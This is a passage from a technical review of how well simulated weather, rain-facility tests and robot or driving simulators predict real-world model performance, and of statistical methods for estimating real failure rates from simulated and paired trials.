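Such comparisons are fewer and weaker for engine-rendered weather. A direct equivalent would test a few dozen models in both rendered and real fog and report the correlation between the two sets of scores. *SHIFT* (Sun, Segu and colleagues, 2022) comes closest, with a dataset of more than 70 hours of driving in CARLA. The dataset has 2.5 million labelled frames from eight simulated locations, with changes in cloud, rain, fog, time of day and traffic.

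Sun and colleagues trained several detection and segmentation models on clear-weather data and measured how far their scores fell in other conditions. They describe the trend as similar to that on BDD100K, the large American driving dataset. This is weaker evidence than a correlation across many models, because almost any model loses accuracy in darkness or rain. Accuracy can fall this way on both datasets even when a different model performs best on each.

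The real data provide little evidence about fog, since hardly any of BDD100K's segmentation images show it. The datasets also differ in their streets, cameras and traffic, and nobody matched the strength of the weather between them.

The size of this last problem becomes clear when the SHIFT scores stand next to those from Switzerland. The segmentation scores are mIoU and the detection scores are mAP:

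| Condition | SHIFT, segmentation (DRN-D) | SHIFT, detection (Faster R-CNN) | ACDC, segmentation (DeepLabv2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 54.6% | 41.3% | 44.5% |
| Fog | 62.4% | 21.0% | 33.5% |
| Night | 42.8% | 15.4% | 30.1% |

Night is the hardest condition in every column. In CARLA, rain hurt segmentation more than fog did, but on the Swiss roads fog was clearly worse. The simulated rain may have been heavier than the Swiss rain, or CARLA's wet roads may cause segmentation errors that real wet roads don't. The scores aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. The detector lost less than 6 points in the simulated rain and 26 in the simulated fog, so the order of rain and fog depends on the task even within one simulator.

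Besides its 4,250 sequences with constant conditions, SHIFT has 600 in which the weather or light changes gradually, for example from clear to foggy and back. A tester can use these to find the setting at which a model begins to fail. To apply that result to real roads, someone would still have to work out what visibility or rainfall the setting corresponds to.

### Real sensors in artificial rain

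Some test tracks spray water from overhead nozzles onto a real road and record the scene with real sensors. Because real drops bend and block the light and a real camera records it, nobody has to program the streaks, the camera noise or the order of the processing steps. The tester can also turn the water off and record the same objects in clear air, which gives much more closely matched pairs of recordings than driving a route twice.

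Xia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall*, list several of these facilities. Jtown in Japan produces rain at 30, 50 and 80 millimetres per hour. CARISSMA in Germany can reach about 104, and the PAVIN platform in France makes both rain and fog.

The weather itself remains artificial, and its strength is often different from the label. Xia and colleagues cite calibrations by ROADVIEW, a European research project that measured the rain at two facilities. All figures are in millimetres per hour:

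| Facility | Setting | Measured | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARISSMA | 10 | 8.7 | −13% |
| CARISSMA | 25 | 17.4 | −30% |
| CARISSMA | 50 | 31.2 | −38% |
| PAVIN | 17 | 19 | +12% |
| PAVIN | 50 | 39 | −22% |
| PAVIN | 101 | 83 | −18% |
| PAVIN | 175 | 139 | −21% |

A detector that starts to fail at a CARISSMA setting of 50 is actually failing at about 31. At the same setting, PAVIN produces rain that is 25% heavier, so the same model could pass at one facility and fail at the other. No single correction factor would fix this, because the error changes with the setting.

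A higher setting may not be a harder test. Xia and colleagues describe an experiment at PAVIN in which a lidar, or laser scanner, received fewer points from a target as the rain increased, but the number partly recovered at 120 millimetres per hour. The experimenters attributed the partial recovery to a change of nozzles, which had altered the sizes of the drops and where they fell.

### One setting, six rainfall rates

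Xia and colleagues measured the rain at another facility, a single lane under a row of nozzles, in much finer detail. They chose its lightest setting, "drizzle", and used a laser instrument to measure the size and speed of each drop at 45 points in an area 2.4 metres wide and 7.2 metres long. They compared these measurements with more than 10,000 one-minute samples of natural rain, collected over a year in Zhengzhou, China.

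To calculate a realism score at each point, they arranged the drops in a table by size and speed and used SSIM to compare it, as if it were an image, with the average table for natural rain of about the same intensity. They then lowered the score for combinations of size and speed that never occurred in the natural samples.

A car drives through many points, so the researchers worked out an equivalent rainfall for each path along the lane:

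R_eq = (w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …)

where R is the rainfall at a point and w its realism score. If one point has 6 millimetres per hour with a score of 0.6 and another has 14 with a score of 0.2, the plain average is 10 but the equivalent rainfall is 8, because the more natural rain counts for more. For the six paths, the results in millimetres per hour were:

| Path | Plain average | Equivalent rainfall | Realism |
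|---|---|---|---|
| I | 11.0 | 8.4 ± 1.0 | 0.49 |
| II | 15.8 | 13.2 ± 1.8 | 0.23 |
| III | 15.2 | 13.0 ± 1.6 | 0.25 |
| IV | 11.3 | 11.5 ± 0.3 | 0.43 |
| V | 6.4 | 5.5 ± 0.9 | 0.69 |
| VI | 8.9 | 8.3 ± 0.3 | 0.46 |

A single setting therefore produced between 5.5 and 13.2 millimetres of rain per hour, far more than natural drizzle, which rarely exceeds 1 millimetre per hour. Paths IV and V are about half a metre apart, yet one received twice as much rain as the other, so two cameras on the same car could record quite different amounts of rain.

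The drops also differed from those in natural rain, where larger drops fall faster. At many points in the facility, the instrument measured large numbers of small, slow drops, probably because the nozzles broke the water up too finely. The drops were least natural along the two wettest paths.

This affects vision even when the rainfall rate is correct. For drops of diameter D falling at speed v, the rainfall rate R depends on their volume, while the light they deflect depends on their area. Combining the two gives an attenuation coefficient of roughly

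β = 3R / (D v)

At a rainfall rate of 10 millimetres per hour, visibility is almost five kilometres if the drops are 2 millimetres wide and fall at 6.5 metres per second. It is about 360 metres if they are half a millimetre wide and fall at 2 metres per second. A rain gauge would show the same rate in both cases, but only the smaller drops would hide a distant cyclist.

Xia and colleagues also tested how a lidar responded to a dummy 20 metres away, comparing the number and strength of the returning points with recordings from natural rain. Paths IV and VI came closest, and the researchers recommend these two for testing. Although Path V had the most natural drops, the lidar received more points there than in natural rain.

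The check provides little evidence about cameras. A lidar sends out its own light and times the echo, while a camera collects daylight or lamplight over the whole exposure. Xia and colleagues left cameras out because lighting, exposure, background texture and image processing affect them more than lidars. The same factors make rain difficult to simulate for a vision model. A path that suits a lidar may give a camera the wrong streaks or contrast. Testing this would require photographs of the same target in natural and artificial rain.

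The study also covers only one facility and one setting. Its natural samples stop at 20 millimetres per hour, so it has no reference for the heavier rain that most facilities advertise.

### Giving simulated rain a unit

A rain facility's setting is in physical units, and an operator can measure the real water it produces, but the setting can still be off by more than a third. A simulator's rain setting usually has no unit, so nobody can predict how a model will perform on a road from a claim that it "withstands 60% rain".

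The number of particles in simulated rain does not indicate a rainfall rate. At 10 millimetres per hour, rain with 2-millimetre drops contains about 100 drops per cubic metre. CARLA's box of rain around each camera is 50 metres long and 40 metres wide, so at that density a layer one metre high would contain about 200,000 drops. HoloOcean's manual describes 1,000 to 4,000 particles as realistic. The rain may look realistic with that many, but each particle has to represent many drops.

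A tester can instead measure what reaches the virtual camera. The test with a black-and-white board works for rain as well as fog, and repeating it at several distances shows whether the loss of light increases with distance as it should. The tester should measure at more than one setting, because the CARISSMA error tripled between the lowest and highest settings. In a simulator with patchy fog or local showers, the tester should also measure along the whole route, because a reading at one point may be as unrepresentative as one from a single gauge under the nozzles.

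For rain, the tester also needs the length, brightness and density of the streaks, and could check these against photographs from a facility. Researchers would measure the drops, photograph a target with the water on and off, and render the same lane with the same drops, much as Xie and colleagues did with mist in a glass box. If a set of models lost about as much accuracy in the render as in the photographs, the simulator would have passed a test with known inputs. Because the rain would come from nozzles, its drops would have to resemble natural ones before anyone relied on the result for an ordinary wet road.

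## Simulated and real scores of robots and vehicles

A robot's mistakes change what it sees next. If it misjudges a cup's position, its hand goes to the wrong place, and the next camera image shows the hand there. Closed-loop tests, such as the drone landings in AirSim, include this feedback. The program that turns camera images into movements is called a policy. Roboticists usually score it by its success rate, the share of attempts in which it completes the task.

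With this feedback, a small perception error can correct itself or grow into a failure. A closed-loop simulator also has to reproduce more than the look of the scene, because friction, contact and motors affect the score too.

### Errors that shrink and errors that grow

In its *X2Real Technical Report*, the robotics company X Square Robot (2026) compared how one policy performed on a physical robot in a booth and in a virtual copy of that booth. The company trained the policy only on real demonstrations. It replayed recorded arm movements in the simulator and adjusted the motor control until the virtual arm followed them to within millimetres.

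In one task, the robot had to put a spoon in a bowl. The physical robot picked up the spoon on the first try and succeeded in every test. The simulated robot typically needed many tries, ten in one example, but succeeded 80% of the time. In another task, the robot had to put a pair of glasses on a shelf. It succeeded in 70% of the physical tests and none of the simulated ones. A failed attempt could fold the legs of the glasses, and the policy could not recover after that happened.

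Repeated attempts can hide a large gap between simulated and real success rates. Suppose a grasp works 90% of the time on the physical robot and 20% of the time in simulation. With one try, the rates differ by 70 percentage points. With ten independent tries, the simulated rate rises to 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%, and the physical rate rises to nearly 100%, so the difference shrinks to 11 points.

The score also depends on when the test ends. *MolmoSpaces* (Kim, Pumacay and colleagues, 2026) presents more than 230,000 virtual indoor scenes for testing robots. It reports that policies sometimes completed a task and then undid it before time ran out. A test that stops at the first success therefore gives a higher score than one that checks the scene at the end.

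### Driving and recorded images

Testers can score a driving model offline by showing it recorded images and comparing its steering with a human driver's. The model doesn't control the car, so its errors can't build up.

Two models with the same average absolute steering error on recorded images can take a car different distances off course. For example, two models might each be wrong by half a degree in every image when steering a car with axles 2.7 metres apart on a straight road. If one model always errs to the left and nothing corrects it, the car is about 1.5 metres off course after 30 metres. If the other alternates between left and right errors every metre, the car is about 5 centimetres off course after the same distance.

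*On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (Codevilla et al., 2018) compared models' offline errors with their driving in the CARLA simulator. Two models with the same offline error could drive very differently. Offline scores predicted driving better when the researchers chose the test images and the error measure more carefully.

In *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Haq and colleagues found that simulated driving exposed many safety violations that offline tests missed. Large offline errors always led to violations, so a bad offline score was more informative than a good one.

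In *Model vs System Level Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2023) repeated that comparison and added a small radio-controlled car. Offline failures agreed with failures in simulated and physical driving when the researchers used accurate labels and looked at images from just before the car failed. The disagreement therefore depends partly on which images the offline test includes.

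NAVSIM scores for driving models in snow and fog are limited in a similar way, because the models never receive camera images taken along the path they planned.

### Nine navigation models in one room

*Sim2Real Predictivity* (Kadian, Truong and colleagues, 2020) measured how well the Habitat simulator predicts a physical robot's performance. Its measure, the Sim2Real Correlation Coefficient (SRCC), is the Pearson correlation between the models' simulated and real scores, with one pair of scores per model.

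The robot had to reach a point given by its distance and direction, using steps of 25 centimetres and turns of 30 degrees. It succeeded if it stopped within 20 centimetres of the goal. The researchers arranged cardboard obstacles in three layouts in a room of 6.5 by 10 metres, and scanned each layout to make a virtual copy. They ran each of nine models three times on five routes per layout, which gave 405 physical runs and 405 simulated ones. The physical runs took about 40 hours.

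The start and goal positions were the same in both settings, so location does not complicate the comparison as it does for segmentation models tested on German and Swiss streets.

Besides success, the researchers scored path efficiency. A failed run scores zero, and a successful one scores the length of the shortest possible path divided by the length of the path taken. They first used almost the same simulator settings as a 2019 navigation competition. With these settings, nearly all the models succeeded in almost every simulated run, but their success on the physical robot varied widely, and the SRCC for success was only 0.18.

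One cause was the way Habitat handled collisions. When a simulated robot hit a wall, it slid along the wall. The program counted the straight line between the robot's old and new positions as the distance travelled, even if that line went through the wall. Models trained in this simulator learned to use these shortcuts. The physical robot stopped when it touched an obstacle, so the same behaviour failed.

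The researchers then searched for better settings. If θ stands for the simulator's settings, S(θ) for the simulated scores and R for the real ones, they looked for the θ that makes SRCC(S(θ), R) as large as possible. They tried sliding on and off, each with 11 levels of random error in the robot's movements. The best setting had no sliding and no random error:

| Measure | Competition settings | Tuned settings |
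|---|---|---|
| SRCC for success | 0.18 | 0.84 |
| SRCC for path efficiency | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| Pairs of models in the wrong order, by efficiency | 9 of 36 | 5 of 36 |
| Average gap between simulated and real efficiency | 0.14 | 0.05 |

Kadian and colleagues never tested the tuned simulator on new cases. They chose the best of 22 settings using the same nine models and three layouts that produced the final correlations. They also ran the models in scans of other buildings, where turning off sliding again lowered the scores, but they did not test the robot in those buildings. With nine models, the 95% confidence interval for an SRCC of 0.84 is about 0.41 to 0.97, even before accounting for the choice among 22 settings.

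Turning off sliding will probably help elsewhere, because it corrects a known error in the physics. It is less clear that removing movement error will. The simulator predicted best without it, which is odd because real robots don't move perfectly. The researchers suggest that their model of this error did not match the robot.

### When the best policy comes second

Even when SRCC is high, the policy with the best simulated score may not be the best in reality. Mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) measures how serious such ranking errors are. It comes from SIMPLER, a simulated test suite for robot arms. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) gives the formula.

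For each pair of policies i and j, with real success rates Rᵢ and Rⱼ, the rank violation is

V(i, j) = |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| if simulation puts the two in the wrong order, and 0 otherwise.

MMRV takes the largest violation for each policy and averages these over all N policies:

MMRV = (max V(1, j) + max V(2, j) + … + max V(N, j)) / N

Suppose three policies have these success rates in reality and in two simulators:

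| | Reality | Simulator 1 | Simulator 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 60% | 80% | 50% |
| Policy B | 70% | 78% | 51% |
| Policy C | 10% | 20% | 49% |
| Pearson correlation with reality | | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Best policy in simulation | | A | B |
| MMRV | | 0.067 | 0 |

Simulator 1 has the higher correlation, mainly because policy C scores far lower than the others in both columns. But it ranks A above B, although B scores 10 points higher in reality. The largest violation is 0.10 for A, 0.10 for B and 0 for C, so the MMRV is 0.20/3, or 0.067. Simulator 2 ranks all three correctly, but its scores are so close together that a tester would need about 20,000 runs per policy to be reasonably sure that B beats A.

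MMRV can also be low when a simulator makes the most important mistake, ranking the wrong policy first. If the tester adds seven poor policies and simulator 1 ranks them all correctly, its MMRV falls to 0.02, but the simulator still ranks A first. Someone who wants only the best policy should also report how much worse the simulator's first choice performs in reality than the best real policy, which is 10 points in this example.

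### Why recent results disagree

Four studies from 2026 report correlations ranging from almost perfect to very weak:

| Study | What the researchers compared | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Policies that pick up objects | Pearson 0.96, rank 0.98 |
| X Square Robot | One policy on five general tasks | Pearson 0.96 |
| X Square Robot | The same policy on all eight tasks | Pearson 0.74 |
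| Liu, Shen and colleagues | Nine policies on a wide range of tasks | Rank 0.18 to 0.58 |
| Navasardyan and colleagues | Thirteen programs that judge recordings | Rank 0.95 |

The task explains part of the disagreement. Kim and colleagues only required a robot to lift an object one centimetre. Their real scores came from 752 picking tasks in RoboArena, a project in which several institutions test policies on physical robots. The real rooms and objects did not match the simulated ones, so the result applies to average picking ability and can't show whether a policy that fails on a particular simulated mug will fail on a real one. The correlations for opening and closing drawers and cupboards were also positive, but less certain because there were fewer real attempts.

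Even the strong result for picking depends on how the instructions are worded. With one form of instruction, the policy π0 scored 14 points below its successor π0.5 in simulation. When the researchers used wording that was more common in the policies' training data, the two scored within one point of each other. A tester could therefore change one policy's apparent lead over another without changing the scene.

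The correlations from X Square Robot compare tasks instead of policies. They show that tasks that were hard in simulation tended to be hard in reality for this one policy, but they provide no evidence about which of two policies is better. The lower figure covers all eight tasks, including three that need precise control (placing the glasses, sliding a ring onto a rod and stacking cups). Both figures are uncertain because there are so few tasks. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.51 to almost 1 for the five general tasks, and from 0.07 to 0.95 for all eight.

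Contact also mattered in the study with the weakest correlations. *A Toolkit for Robot Process Assessment* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents PRM-as-a-Judge 1.5, software that estimates from a video how far a robot has progressed through its task, and applies it to RoboDojo, a set of physical and simulated tests. Robots did much worse in reality than in simulation at hanging mugs and inserting tubes, but slightly better on average at filling a pen holder. A small error in a simulator's positions or friction can ruin one task and hardly affect another. For example, a peg that is two millimetres off may jam in a hole, while a pen still falls into the holder with the same error.

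The narrow range of ability in that study also made a high correlation hard to reach. Suppose that each policy has a true ability, and that its simulated and real scores each add an independent error. If the abilities have a standard deviation σ and the errors a standard deviation e, the expected correlation is about

r = σ² / (σ² + e²)

With an error of 5 points, the correlation between simulated and real scores is 0.94 when abilities vary by 20 points but 0.50 when they vary by 5, even though the simulator is equally accurate in both cases.

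In RoboDojo, π0.5 succeeded in 17% of its real attempts, while each of the other eight policies succeeded in less than 5%. Most of the published percentages fit 170 attempts per policy, so the policies in second and seventh place differ by about five successes, and chance could easily change their order. The Pearson correlation between simulated and real success rates is 0.71 across all nine policies, but it falls to 0.19 without π0.5. The simulated and physical parts of RoboDojo share only six tasks, which also lowers the agreement between their scores for reasons unrelated to the simulator's accuracy.

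The simulation was better for choosing the best policy than the correlations suggest. Of the nine policies, π0.5 had the highest success rate in both settings. The lowest rank correlation, 0.18, was for the furthest progress the policies made, but even on that measure the same two policies came first and second in both settings, and all the disagreement was among the other seven.

Mixing tasks can instead raise a correlation. Silwal, Yadav and colleagues (2023), in *What Do We Learn from a Large-Scale Study of Pre-Trained Visual Representations*, compared five image networks that supply the visual input for a robot's policy. For four tasks, they trained one set of policies on simulated demonstrations and another on real ones, then tested each set in the setting it was trained for. Across all 20 combinations of network and task, the SRCC was 0.895. Within single tasks, their published scores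 give correlations of only 0.66 to 0.79. The overall figure is higher partly because some tasks, such as moving the arm to a set position, were easy for every network in both settings.

The match between the setups also mattered. When Silwal and colleagues replaced their own simulations with scores from a general test suite, the SRCC fell to −0.475. Even the matched simulations predicted only how useful a network would be after new training on real demonstrations. Policies trained in simulation mostly failed on the physical robots. When the task was to move the arm to a set position, four of the five networks scored at least 90% in simulation, but all five scored zero on the robot.

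### Judging a recording instead of acting

*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested models that watch a recording of a robot and decide whether it completed its task. The models did not control the robot, so their mistakes could not change what they saw next. This removes the control and contact errors that can weaken the correlations for policies. The models also varied widely in ability, with average scores from 50% (chance) to 77%. Both facts make the rank correlation of 0.95 easier to reach.

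Choosing a model by its score on simulated recordings can mean picking one that does worse on real ones. Only two of the 14 collections of recordings were simulated, and the open model Qwen3-VL-8B came first in one of them with 79%. On the real recordings it averaged 68%, 8 points below Google's Gemini 3 Flash.

Navasardyan and colleagues also report a smaller variance in simulation (0.0089) than for real recordings (0.0135), and conclude that simulation masks differences between models. Their table of average scores doesn't support this conclusion. The standard deviation of the 13 models' averages is about 9 points in both settings, and slightly larger in simulation. The higher variance for real recordings may include differences in difficulty between the 11 real collections used for those averages.

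### Blur, contrast and light

A simulator that ranks policies well in ordinary scenes can still mispredict which ones withstand changed conditions. *A Practical Recipe* tested five policies on a physical robot arm and in three simulators, using nine tabletop tasks where possible. It changed one factor at a time: the appearance of the scene, the positions of the objects, the wording of the instruction, or the objects themselves. The visual changes included blur, contrast and the colour of the light, but not weather. The results do not separate image-space changes from changes to the simulated light.

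For the visual changes, the three simulators gave these results:

| | Rank correlation | MMRV | Best policy | Relative harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-Arena | 0.0 | 0.188 | π0.5 | 0.10 |
| SIMPLER | 0.7 | 0.102 | GR00T N1.7 | 0.54 |
| REALM | 0.6 | 0.046 | π0.5 | 0.00 |
| Physical robot | | | GR00T N1.7 | 0.01 |

SIMPLER had the highest rank correlation and ranked the right policy first. REALM ranked the wrong policy first, but its ranking errors were smaller as measured by mean maximum rank violation (MMRV). MMRV is an average over policies, and the two that REALM reversed at the top each add at least the real gap between them to the sum being averaged. With five policies and an MMRV of 0.046, that gap is at most 5 × 0.046/2, or about 11 points.

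The order of the top policies in the real tests is uncertain. The researchers made five physical attempts per task, or 45 for each policy under visual changes. If two policies each succeed 50% of the time, the difference between their measured success rates has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. Five policies are also too few to draw a firm conclusion about a simulator, since a random order would reach a rank correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time.

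The last column shows how harmful the visual changes were compared with the other changes. For each policy, the researchers calculated

(highest success rate − success rate under this change) / (highest − lowest)

where the highest and lowest rates are taken over all the kinds of change. A value of 0 means that this change did the least harm, and 1 means that it did the most. On the physical robot, visual changes did the least harm for almost every policy. VLA-Arena and REALM were close to this, but in SIMPLER visual changes did more harm than new wording. The scale there is slightly different because SIMPLER had no test with new objects.

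The two kinds of agreement are therefore separate. SIMPLER was best at ranking policies under visual changes and worst at estimating how much those changes mattered. VLA-Arena estimated the harm almost correctly, but its ranking was unrelated to the real one. A value near 0 doesn't mean that a policy withstands blur or poor light, because the calculation leaves out the unchanged scene. The visual changes could have caused a large loss and still have been the mildest of the four.

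Kim and colleagues compared changed scenes with unchanged ones, but only in simulation. Changing the brightness of the light had little effect on the policy π0.5. Covering the camera on the robot's wrist reduced the policy's success rate to 2%, and covering the external camera reduced it to 20%. The light may have had little effect because the policy is robust or because the simulator makes dim light too easy, and there are no matching physical tests to distinguish the two.

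*A Practical Recipe* also tried to improve REALM's predictions by briefly training the policies on simulated demonstrations. Ten demonstrations per task raised the average rank correlation over all four kinds of change from 0.70 to 0.875. With twenty, the simulator's predictions of which changes did the most harm were worse than with no extra training. The paper chose the best number of demonstrations using the same physical tests that produced the final score, so, as with the tuned navigation simulator, the improvement still needs to be tested on new policies and tasks.

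## Estimating real failure rates from simulated tests

A simulator can rank policies correctly and still be wrong about how often each one fails. To estimate a real failure rate, the tester has to weight the simulated scenes by how often they occur in use, then measure the simulator's error with real trials.

### Weighting the scenes

Suppose a tester runs a driving model through 1,000 clear and 1,000 foggy scenes in a simulator, and it fails in 2 of the clear scenes and 100 of the foggy ones. That is 5.1% of all the scenes, but if fog makes up only 1% of driving, the weighted failure rate is

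0.99 × 0.002 + 0.01 × 0.10 = 0.003, or 0.3%.

If fog actually makes up 2% of driving, the rate rises to 0.4%, so the estimate depends on good weather statistics as well as a good simulator. Most of the sampling error now comes from the clear scenes, because they carry 99% of the weight and their two failures in 1,000 could easily have been one or four. Adding clear scenes would therefore improve the estimate of the overall rate more than adding foggy ones, although more foggy scenes would help the tester find weaknesses.

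Simulated traffic situations also need to be weighted by how often they occur on real roads. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) describes a simulated test that estimates a vehicle's crash rate. The test assumes that each surrounding driver's next move depends only on the current situation, so the probability of a whole episode in ordinary traffic can be calculated. Records of ordinary driving contain few dangerous events, so a simulator built from them can get the number of crashes wrong. The method therefore adds human errors to the simulated drivers' behavior and adjusts how often each error occurs until the mix of crash types matches real statistics.

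The adjustment assumes that doubling the frequency of an error doubles the number of crashes it causes. That would be wrong for crashes that need two errors at once, although repeating the adjustment can correct some of the mismatch. Matching the crash statistics also doesn't show that the camera images are realistic, since a simulator could produce the right number of rear-end collisions with fog that is much too thin.

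*Towards Full-Scenario Safety Evaluation of Automated Vehicles* (2025) proposes leaving the weights out. It measures what share of the range of possible scenarios is dangerous for a vehicle, and argues that comparing highly automated vehicles this way gives approximately the same result as comparing their crash rates. This can't be true of every pair of vehicles, since one that crashes in a few common scenarios may crash more often than one that crashes in many rare ones. Estimating an actual failure rate still requires the weights.

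### Why more simulated runs are not enough

Suppose that the weights are right, but a model that fails in 10% of real trials fails in only 6% of simulated ones. These are typical results from different numbers of simulated runs:

| Simulated runs | Estimated failure rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6% | 1.3% to 10.7% |
| 10,000 | 6% | 5.5% to 6.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 6% | 5.95% to 6.05% |

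With 100 runs, the interval still includes the true rate of 10%. With a million, it is a hundred times narrower and excludes the true rate. The expected squared error is

b² + v/k

where b is the simulator's bias (here 4 percentage points), v is the variance of the result from one run to the next, and k is the number of runs. Extra runs shrink only the second term.

### Correcting the simulator with paired trials

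Only real trials can reveal the simulator's bias. As in the 3DB room test, the tester pairs each real trial with a simulated copy of the same scene. If the model fails in 10 of 100 real trials and in 7 of their simulated copies, the simulated failure rate is 3 percentage points too low on these pairs. If the model then fails in 6% of 10,000 further simulated runs, the corrected estimate is 6% + 3% = 9%.

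Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. If F is a real result and G the simulated result for the same scene, the estimate is

(average of G over the further simulated runs) + (average of F − G over the pairs)

If a simulator always underestimates the failure rate by the same amount, the final estimate is still unbiased, because the second term cancels the error. But the two sets of scenes must have the same mix of conditions. If the pairs all come from clear days, they can't correct the simulator's error in fog.

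The correction has a sampling error of its own. When simulated and real results have the same variance, subtracting G makes the estimate more precise only if their correlation is above 0.5, even with unlimited simulation. The method of control variates avoids this problem by multiplying G by a factor β, which is smaller when the simulator is less informative. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, derive the variance of the estimate with the best choice of β:

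(σ²/n) × (1 − ρ² k/(k + n))

Here σ² is the variance of the real results, n the number of pairs, k the number of further simulated runs, and ρ the correlation between F and G. An estimate from the real trials alone would have variance σ²/n.

With 100 pairs, 10,000 simulated runs and a correlation of 0.7, the factor in brackets is 1 − 0.49 × 0.990 = 0.515. The estimate is therefore about as precise as one from 100/0.515 = 194 real trials. Unlimited simulation would raise this only to 196. A better correlation is worth far more:

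| Correlation between paired results | Real trials that would give the same precision |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 |
| 0.3 | 110 |
| 0.5 | 133 |
| 0.7 | 194 |
| 0.9 | 505 |
| 0.99 | about 3,400 |

The tester has to estimate the correlation from the pairs. If 100 pairs give an estimate of 0.7, the true value could be from about 0.58 to 0.79, which corresponds to 150 to 260 real trials.

### Trials, not average scores

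The formula uses the correlation between matched trials of a single system. The correlations across policies in robot studies are computed from one average score per policy, so they can't be used in the formula.

Suppose four policies succeed in 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of trials, both in simulation and in reality. The correlation between their average simulated and real scores is 1. But if a policy's failures in simulated scenes are unrelated to its failures in the matching real scenes, its trial-level correlation is 0, and 10,000 simulated runs don't improve the estimate of its failure rate from 100 real trials.

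The trial-level correlation also depends on how common failures are. The 3DB room test had equal numbers of simulated successes and failures, and the simulated and real results agreed 85% of the time. If the simulator was equally reliable for successes and failures, the correlation was 0.7. If only 2% of scenes fail in simulation and both kinds of simulated result are still right 85% of the time, the real failure rate is the 16% calculated earlier, and the correlation falls to 0.26. The 100 pairs would then provide only as much information as 107 real trials.

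### Savings with robots and cars

In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025), Badithela, Snyder and colleagues applied prediction-powered inference to a robot arm. They gathered about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and made a 3D model of each from a single photograph. The arm tried to pick up each object and put it on a plate or in a box, both on a real table and in a simulated copy. Because a tiny change in position can decide whether a grasp succeeds, they averaged the simulated results over 20 slightly different positions for every real one.

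Luo and Yang's team used control variates for cars and a four-legged robot. For the cars, they rebuilt recorded drives in a simulator and compared measurements such as the distance to the nearest vehicle. The savings in both studies followed the correlation closely:

| Test | Pairs | Correlation | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm, policy trained on one task | 60 | 0.72 | over 25% |
| Arm, policy π0, four starting positions | 60 | 0.59 | over 20% |
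| Arm, policy π0, three starting positions | 60 | −0.05 | none |
| Car at intersections, distance to nearest vehicle | 138 | 0.995 | 83% |
| Four-legged robot, error in speed | 200 | 0.07 | under 1% |

For the car, 138 pairs of real recordings and simulated copies gave an estimate as precise as 807 real samples would have. The choice of measurement probably helped, since a vehicle that passes close by in the recording also passes close by in the copy. It is much harder to predict whether the car will make a rare mistake.

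The two results for π0 differ only in whether they include one starting position. That position was hard both on the real table and in simulation, and including it produced most of the correlation. Among the other three positions, the simulated results did not predict which real attempts would go worse. A set of driving scenes that mixes clear air with thick fog could have a high correlation for the same reason, even if the simulated results did not predict which foggy scenes were dangerous. The tester could get some of the same benefit without a simulator by estimating the failure rate separately for each condition.

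For the first policy, the variance formula would predict a saving of nearly half, well above the measured figure. Badithela and colleagues deliberately used wider confidence intervals that remain valid in small samples. They warn that intervals from control variates can be too narrow, because the method estimates the variance from a few pairs. In a check that treated one simulator as the real world and another as its simulation, those intervals missed the true value more often as the number of simulated runs grew. The experiment only approximately meets a condition of their own guarantee, because the extra simulated objects came from a different library. The correction would be off if those objects were easier or harder to grasp than the real ones.

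Training a program to predict real results from simulated ones can raise a poor correlation. For the four-legged robot, a small neural network that also received the commanded speed raised the correlation from 0.07 to 0.62. The Sim2Val paper says that matching the improved precision without simulation would take 38% more real tests, but that figure excludes the 50 pairs used to train the network. Compared with using all 200 real tests directly, the variance fell by only 6%, which about a dozen more real tests would also have achieved.

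In *X4Val*, Luo, Watson and colleagues (2026) extended the method to cases without matched trials. They train a network on data from simulations, earlier software versions or tests in other places to predict the result of a real trial from a description of the scene. They average its predictions over many real scenes where the system has not been tested, then correct the average with the real trials they have. The method allows for biased predictions, but all the real scenes, tested and untested, must come from the conditions in which the system will be used.

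In one test, researchers used earlier results from the United States to help estimate a driving model's planning error in Germany. The estimate's variance was 15 to 20% lower than with German tests alone. In another, they used results from five earlier versions of a model to help evaluate a sixth. This reduced the variance by 38.4%, so 200 tests gave about the same precision as 325 would have without the earlier results. The "real" results in the second experiment came from closed-loop simulation, so it shows that the statistical method works, but not that a simulator predicts driving on a road.

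None of the three papers measures the savings in fog, rain or snow. Doing so would require paired trials in measured weather. A hundred frames from one foggy morning are not 100 independent trials, because they share the same road, light and fog. A test facility could supply more pairs, but the tester would have to measure the weather there, because Xia and colleagues report rain settings that are wrong by more than a third.

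### When failures are too rare to see

If a system fails with probability p in each independent trial, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives the largest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence:

p ≈ 3/n

A system that completes a hundred trials without a failure could still have a failure rate of 3%. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. The same calculation applies to rates per kilometre, so showing that a car has fewer than one serious crash per 100 million kilometres takes about 300 million kilometres without one. The result applies only to the conditions and software version tested.

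Simulation can't remove this limit by itself. Every real failure is either one that the simulator also shows or one that it misses, so

real failure rate ≤ simulated failure rate + rate of missed failures

Only paired trials measure the last term, the rate of missed failures. If 100 pairs contain no missed failures, the rate could still be as high as 3%. A million simulated runs without a failure would bring the first term close to zero but would not lower that 3% bound. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 without further assumptions would take 30,000 pairs, as many real trials as before.

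The usual formulas can hide the problem. If all 100 real trials and their copies succeed, every difference is zero, so the estimated variance is also zero. A tester who accepts this estimate would report a failure rate of exactly zero with no uncertainty.

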